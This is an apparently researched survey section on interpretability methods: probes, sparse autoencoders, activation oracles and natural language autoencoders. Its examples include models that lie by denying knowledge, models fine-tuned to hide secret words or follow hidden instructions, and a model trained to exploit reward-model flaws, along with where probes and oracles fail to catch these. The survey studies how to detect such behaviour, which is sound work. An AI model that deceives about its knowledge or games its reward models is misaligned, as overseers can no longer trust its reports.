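- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how well a detector ranks errors above correct answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding activations to information from the output raised this score by 0.0016 and 0.0040 on one task, where there was little room to improve, and by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions.
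- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares activations with simple facts about the question, such as its category. Activations predicted whether the answer would be correct at most about 3 percentage points better, which was within the noise.
- *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text predict correctness as well as activations do, or better.

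The last of these also describes a test in which the model reads an ant's moves on a grid, followed by a claimed final position. False positions look just like true ones, so a probe can't separate them by appearance alone. On short paths, a probe distinguished true from false claims with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. So a model can represent an answer better than it reports it, but the probe detects almost nothing when the model hasn't worked out the answer.

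Predicting a model's errors may not require its own activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, classifiers trained on the model's own activations did no better than ones trained on another model's. The researchers suspect that models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. If so, a classifier could do well by recognising hard questions, and this would hide any information found only in the model's own activations.

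### Knowing an answer and telling the truth

Probes may detect whether a model recalls something rather than whether its statement is true. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's activations before it starts to answer, and separates questions the model knows from ones it got wrong in all eight attempts. The probe scored 0.953 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 on Gemma-4-31B. Question length and the popularity of the subject scored at most 0.60, so they don't explain the result. The probe's score fell as model size increased, but this comparison covers only three models from two families.

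Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this signal fails when a false answer draws on things the model associates with the subject, because the activations then look much like those of a correct answer. False answers without such associations form separate clusters that are easy to detect. A probe may therefore miss a confident mistake about a familiar subject, which makes sense, because a model can give a wrong answer without representing that it is wrong.

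Lies are a more promising target, since a model that lies about what it knows must have the knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026) studied this with data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open-weight models produced themselves. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B, so it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

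Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a detector that only checks for a denial scores 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues built one kind of direction from role-play by subtracting honest characters' average activation from deceptive characters' average activation. Adding characters who deny what they know improved this direction's score, but mainly because the direction responded to the wording of denials.

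They therefore built a second direction in which the reply never varies. It uses 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same scripted denials. If $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over the tokens of these replies, the knowledge direction is

$$v \propto \bar{h}_{\text{known}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unknowable}}$$

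This needs no examples of lies, though someone has to know which questions the model can answer.

The decisive test used only replies with the exact words "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. Al Zami and colleagues compared each direction with 1,000 random ones, because even a random direction can partly separate two groups of this size. The knowledge direction exceeded the random range on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The three main role-play directions stayed within the range on Llama and Qwen and reached only its edge on Gemma, but one exceeded it on Mistral.

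Even with the reply held constant, the direction may partly reflect the questions' topic or style, because a text classifier could tell the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time. With a second set of more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, and the new direction passed all 11 criteria that the researchers had set in advance. In a different test on models trained to conceal a user's gender, the direction exceeded the random range by a few hundredths on Llama and failed on Mistral.

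These scores measure ranking, but a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors tested at that level caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

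## Can concepts be found without naming them in advance?

Contrast-consistent search works without labels, but the researcher still chooses the question by writing the contrast pairs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large sample of a model's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and people or language models work out afterwards what each feature represents.

### More concepts than dimensions

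The method assumes that networks store concepts in superposition, meaning they represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in tiny networks that had to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. When each was rarely active, the network stored more of them, with some interference between them.

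Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to represent bridges, poetry and chemistry. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read the concepts, one takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and replaces negative results with zero:

| Concepts in the text | Activation | Dot products | Concepts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
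| Poetry | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bridges and poetry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept is recovered perfectly when it is the only one present, two concepts are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language because most sentences involve only a few subjects. Interference is also much weaker in a real model than in this example, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

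Superposition would also explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. In the example, the first entry of the activation changes with all three concepts.

### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i$, almost all of them zero, which is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild $x$:

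$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector the encoder uses to detect feature $i$, $b_i$ and $b$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise the average of

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

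The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

A dictionary could contain the three directions from the example, with $e_i = d_i$ and no constants. The activation for bridges, (1, 0), then gets the code (1, 0, 0), which decodes to (1, 0). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1. Lowering the feature activation to 0.95 would reduce the loss to 0.0975, the sum of a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, so training makes the active feature slightly too weak.

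In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this shrinkage with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. Another common version, JumpReLU, sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

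### Millions of features

Researchers first showed that the method works on small models, including one with a single layer. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

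About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest dictionary.

The names of features can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is named for its strongest activations, although most of the texts that activate it are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues do report that weaker activations include other bridges and tourist sights.

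Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of the features were dead. In their smaller tests, up to 90% were dead when they took no measures to prevent it. Reconstruction error fell predictably as they added features and computation, but larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude or GPT-4, so much of their work depends on open collections of autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest, which covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The autoencoders have from about 16,000 to 1 million features, and the largest are available at four layers of each model. The chat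 models have separate versions.

### From features to a traced computation

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but doesn't show how the model computed it. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output from a few active features. These features can replace the layer's neurons, so researchers can trace a computation from one feature to the next.

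If the attention patterns and the scale factors in normalisation layers stay fixed, one feature's direct influence on a later one at the same token is a simple product:

$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j = f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

For example, if feature $i$ has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 1 to the input of feature $j$. In an attribution graph, the nodes are active features and the edges are these influences. The nodes are more specific than those of the circuits described earlier, where each node was a whole attention head or MLP layer.

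Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active.
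2. Keep the model's own attention patterns, and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct.
3. Calculate the influence of each node on later nodes and on the output, and remove those that contribute little.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Change the groups' activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

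Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model output answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

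The changed answers are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention holds earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects. The graph also can't explain why an attention head attended to one token and not another, because it is built with the attention patterns held fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and they say even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

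### What a dictionary gets wrong

To measure how much information their autoencoder lost, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero harms prediction so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

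Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every activation its own feature. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly using a single feature, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

Dictionaries also differ in which concepts they contain. McDougall and colleagues note that small dictionaries completely miss some features that larger ones find. In other cases, a general feature in a small dictionary splits into several specific ones in a larger dictionary. If the features were simply the model's own concepts, we would expect a larger dictionary to add missing concepts without splitting the ones already found.

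The preference for sparse codes can produce the opposite error, merging two concepts into one feature. In the two-dimensional example, describing (0.5, 0.87) as bridges plus poetry requires two features, each with an activation of 1. A single "bridges and poetry" feature in that direction requires only one activation of 1. If the two subjects often occur together, training may favour the merged feature even though the network represents them separately.

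In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. A feature for cities might stay inactive on "Paris" because the Paris feature already supplies the city direction. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which requires smaller parts of the dictionary, as well as the whole, to reconstruct the activations. This encourages general features to work without the specific ones. It seems to reduce absorption substantially, but McDougall and colleagues still list splitting, merging and missing features as open problems.

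### Simple probes for harmful requests

Despite these flaws, the features might still be good enough for practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to a nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training. Others contained harmful wording in a harmless task, such as counting the words in a text. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

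An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 0.999 on new kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes with up to 50 features came close to perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but fell further behind on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected probes with only a few features to do better on new kinds of prompt because they would ignore accidental patterns.

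Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on them scored 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompt than one trained on the original activations. On familiar prompts, the difference was only about 0.002, so a test limited to those would have missed most of the loss.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders find a model's concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a good detector of harmful intent may need many concepts. In that case, the experiment would show only that restricting a classifier to a few interpretable concepts doesn't make it generalize better.

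That is a fair objection to treating the result as a test of the dictionary. But Smith and colleagues also wanted to know whether autoencoders were useful, and a method that needed fewer resources did better. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied to Marks that several other practical tests had failed too. On AxBench, for example, sparse autoencoders did much worse than simple methods at both detection and steering. As a result, DeepMind's team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms this, although it also introduces the new collection.

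### Nearly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues questioned the evidence that autoencoders learn real features. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

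The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. The other three types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no directions, only 3 of the 3,200 in one case. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

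Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn less. One version kept random decoder directions throughout training. Another kept random encoder vectors. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. The table gives their main comparison on Gemma-2-2B:

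| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test transfers feature activations from one subject to another. For example, the goal might be to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people there speak French.

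The near-ties are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen directions are not really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore still change the directions substantially. With completely random decoder directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score on the last test to between 0.57 and 0.62.

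The detection test seems to be weak evidence of learning. At one level of sparsity, an autoencoder with random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method.

### Searching for unknown concepts

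Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most of the negative results for autoencoders come from the wrong kind of task. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already named, and direct methods exist for both. An autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the original unsurprisingly does better. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers based on autoencoder features didn't beat ones based on the activations. They argue that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

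To find out what makes people click on news headlines, for example, researchers led by Movva trained an autoencoder on vector representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Other researchers have used features to compare versions of a model, or to find out what people reward when they choose between two answers. In one dataset of such choices, people often preferred the toxic answer.

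Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work than in safety monitoring, where a monitor built on a feature that misses half the cases would miss them too. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests may still lead researchers to suspect that protests attract readers. They can then test that idea by labeling the headlines directly, without the autoencoder.

A feature for question marks in their autoencoder also led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless prompts in an early version of their training data contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which presumably also helped the linear probe that later beat the autoencoder.

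But discovery methods also need fair comparisons. Smith and colleagues note that other researchers found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Marks mentions that simple semantic search also did well in an exercise where researchers had to discover a model's hidden objective. Another concern is that the autoencoders mostly missed rare features in the artificial data, and an unexpected problem in a model may well be rare.

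Marks sees more value in a third kind of task, where the concept is known but no available data isolates it. An example is telling whether a model reports what it believes or what it thinks a person believes. In an earlier experiment, Marks and others removed gender bias from a classifier of people's professions by switching off autoencoder features that a person judged to be about gender. They needed no examples that separated gender from profession. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the experiment is weak evidence that autoencoders can solve harder cases.

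Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, which makes the relevant features hard to find. To reduce that number, Der, Kamath and Thompson, in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, trained an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. In one turn, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. For that turn, the strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

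They then had a language model judge the features for a larger set of turns. It chose the averaged features over the ordinary ones as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features, which often identify specific words, and 74% of the time with the averaged ones.

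## Can a language model read another model's activations?

A large sparse autoencoder has far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label features and neurons. More recently, they have trained language models to take in activations directly and either answer questions about them or describe them in ordinary text.

### Labelling neurons automatically

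Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads text excerpts marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some text.
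3. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations, with 1 as a perfect match.

The vast majority of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI, just over 1,000, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions.

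A high score shows only that a description predicts when the neuron is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* took the same labels and tested whether each neuron responded to all the texts its label covers and to no others, and whether intervening on the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the labels with the highest GPT-4 confidence had high error rates, and intervening on their neurons had little or no effect.

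Researchers now label sparse autoencoder features in much the same way, and this method has the same weakness. Goel and colleagues found that the texts that activate a feature hardly help to predict whether suppressing it will change the model's answer.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers questions about the activations from a single run, whereas a label describes a neuron or feature across many texts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended an earlier method, LatentQA, by training oracles on a wider range of tasks.

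The oracle is a copy of the target model, the model under study, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

If $h_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the formula rescales $v_i$ to (0, 5) and adds it to $h_i$ to get (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

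The training data contains about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model received, such as what tone it should use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations

Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

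Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned versions of the target models, which were not in the oracles' training data. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B had each been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. For models fine-tuned on bad advice, such as bad financial advice, the oracle helped an auditor identify the subject of the training about as well as an existing specialised method did.

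Another test used models fine-tuned on biographies of invented people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle was asked about details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models answered correctly over 80% of the time, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

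### Vague answers and unreliable confidence

Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and invented details when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, which the paper calls text inversion, where the oracle recovers part of the text from the activations and paraphrases it. Oracles can do this because much of their training consists of predicting nearby tokens. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can guess from general knowledge.

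*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test for text inversion. The oracle receives activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier text, and the test checks whether its answers differ as they should. Oracles trained with the paper's improved recipe did significantly better on this test.

An auditor also needs to know which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The oracles were right on 17 to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. For example, one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and an incorrect one.

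Repeating the question 20 times worked better. In the same two examples, the correct answer came up in 75% of the repeats and the incorrect one in 10%. When an auditor could list the 20 possible words in advance, comparing the probabilities the oracle gave each word worked best. This more than doubled accuracy for one oracle, partly because generic words such as "secret" no longer competed with the right answer. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding usually can't write such a list.

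### Oracles that learn a blind spot

One might expect an oracle to read a modified model better after training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, trained an oracle on each copy, and compared these with an oracle trained on the original model. The table gives results for copies that hint at their word and had no other fine-tuning data:

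| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word (%) | Named the word or a close associate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about their word, which every oracle found harder to read.

A probe could still detect the hidden word inside oracles that failed to name it, so the information was lost between the oracle's internal representation and its answer. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that ablating the oracle's middle-to-late layers restored its ability to name the word, and that failing oracles were usually confident. A possible explanation is that the hidden word leaves a trace in every training activation, and the oracle learns to ignore it because a signal that is always present doesn't help tell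 one training answer from another.

This matters for auditing because an auditor may have access only to the suspect model, and an oracle trained on that model could be worst at detecting what the auditor is looking for.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and an auditor has to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The procedure is as follows:

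1. Run the target model on ordinary text, record activations from one middle-to-late layer, and scale each to length one.
2. Make two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study, and turns the description back into an activation.
3. Give both a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
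4. Continue with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier way of writing, so that the text stays readable.

If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

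$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

For example, if always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The measured fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction still improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the variance explained, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

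### Changing the rhyme

An NLA can also be used for interventions. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

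They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in this description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If $\Delta$ is the new reconstruction minus the old one, they changed the model's activation at that single token to

$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model could then write "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

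The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Its system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the system prompt, and the resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, but the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

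### Russian replies and hidden motives

NLAs have been most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian. The descriptions showed the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language.

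This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such examples.

They also tested whether NLAs help an auditing agent, a language model that independently investigates another model. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models. It had learned of 52 such flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and had learned to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it found that the target knew it was exploiting these flaws.

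Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The text used to train the NLA didn't mention the invented study, but the NLA started as a copy of the modified model, which had been trained on text about it.

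The improvement is large in relative terms, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditor found. It gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the target's pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the documents about the study almost immediately. When the auditor could search all the training data, it looked mainly at data from the later stages, and the NLA raised the success rate. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models at all.

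### How often descriptions are false

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, invented details that the input doesn't support. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026), the text says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicates that the text ends with someone's real name, but gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

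They split descriptions from four released NLAs into single claims and had a language model compare each claim with the input. Another test measured how well a reader who saw only the description could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense:

| Target model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Share of the description in such claims (%) |
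|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, so the third column overstates the share of false claims. Still, a description can be informative overall even when most of its claims have no basis in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text doesn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes when reading descriptions.

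The training objective helps to explain this difference. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions from a released NLA, one at a time, to false alternatives. If $r(z)$ is the reconstruction score of a description $z$ and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ changed, the claim matters to the reconstruction when

$$r(z) - r(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

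At a threshold $\tau$ of 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims mattered, although the full descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share is probably higher, because the test has low sensitivity. But probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many details seem to be missing from the activation, and the verbalizer can invent them with almost no loss of reward.

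Findings differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in NLAs for Claude models stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Lek and colleagues also identified a kind of information that the objective doesn't reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly narrows it to the first two. The reconstructor's best guess is (0, 0) with or without the description, so its average squared error doesn't change. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and is trained to remove the noise, so ruling out two of the four possibilities helps. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness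 and limited the growth in confabulation.

Another remedy is to reward accurate claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 50 training steps in which a language model checked descriptions against the text, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

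### Claims about what the model is thinking

Readers can check a claim about the input against the text, but they have no text to check a claim about the model's thinking, such as that it suspects a trick. A low error rate on the first kind of claim doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the second.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains an activation either. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a sentence can identify an activation without describing what it does in the model. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found early evidence of this. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

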